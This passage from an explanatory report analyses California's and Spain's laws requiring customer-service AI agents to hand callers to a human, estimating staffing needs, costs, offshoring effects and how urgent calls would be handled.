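| 25 | 5% | under 0.1% |

A company could meet California's limit for 97% of customers with 22 advisers, only two more than the calls would keep busy full time. Meeting Spain's three-minute limit for 95% of customers would take 25. A company that already answers its phones promptly would need no extra staff to meet California's limit, so the law mainly affects companies that planned to be understaffed at busy times.

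Appointments weaken the effect further. Suppose the rush lasts two hours, and 50 customers an hour ask for a person during the other eight hours of the day. The day's requests would take about 107 hours of work. If the company booked some of the morning's customers into the afternoon, 13 advisers could finish that work in a ten-hour day, and it would no longer need 22 on Monday morning. So the objection that companies must always staff for the peak applies much more to Spain's law than to California's.

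Making it easier to ask for a person can also increase the number of customers who ask, as Salesforce found on its help site. A company that now makes it hard to reach a person could badly underestimate the staff it will need if it plans from its current number of transfers. But more customers may use the AI agent if it reliably hands them over to a person, as Kagan and colleagues' experiment suggests.

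California's law does not stop a company from dismissing support staff. It also does not require the remaining advisers to be in California or even the United States, so a company could comply by using a contractor's staff in Manila. The federal bill would do more for American jobs because it requires a transfer to a person in the country. A separate California law, which Newsom signed the same week, requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Employers would not have to disclose that a team shrank because they stopped hiring.

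### Costs and urgent calls

CalChamber predicts substantial costs in its letter but gives no estimate. Ten more advisers at $3,200 a month, the American wage used earlier, would cost $384,000 a year before benefits, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Companies with many more calls would pay more, and the cost would matter more to those with low margins. PYMNTS reports that the software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes.

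The objection about urgent problems is more serious. If 30 people are waiting and the company assigns each free adviser to whoever is closest to the 15-minute limit, a customer reporting a stolen card could wait behind one asking about a delivery. But a company with enough advisers to meet the limit would rarely have such a queue. In the example, the average wait with 22 advisers is just under three minutes. Storms and network failures can overwhelm any team, and the law excuses delays they cause.

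On an ordinary busy day, the company can offer an appointment to a customer with a delivery question and immediately help one whose card has been stolen. The law allows this but doesn't require it, so a company could also make the customer with the stolen card wait until the next day. Spain's priority for older and disabled callers protects some of the people most likely to need help quickly, but it depends on who is calling, not on what has happened to them.

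Nobody has yet measured whether either law shortens waits or makes urgent callers wait longer. Supporters relied mainly on surveys and personal experience, and opponents on predictions. Spain's published audits should provide the first figures, but California does not require companies to report their waiting times.
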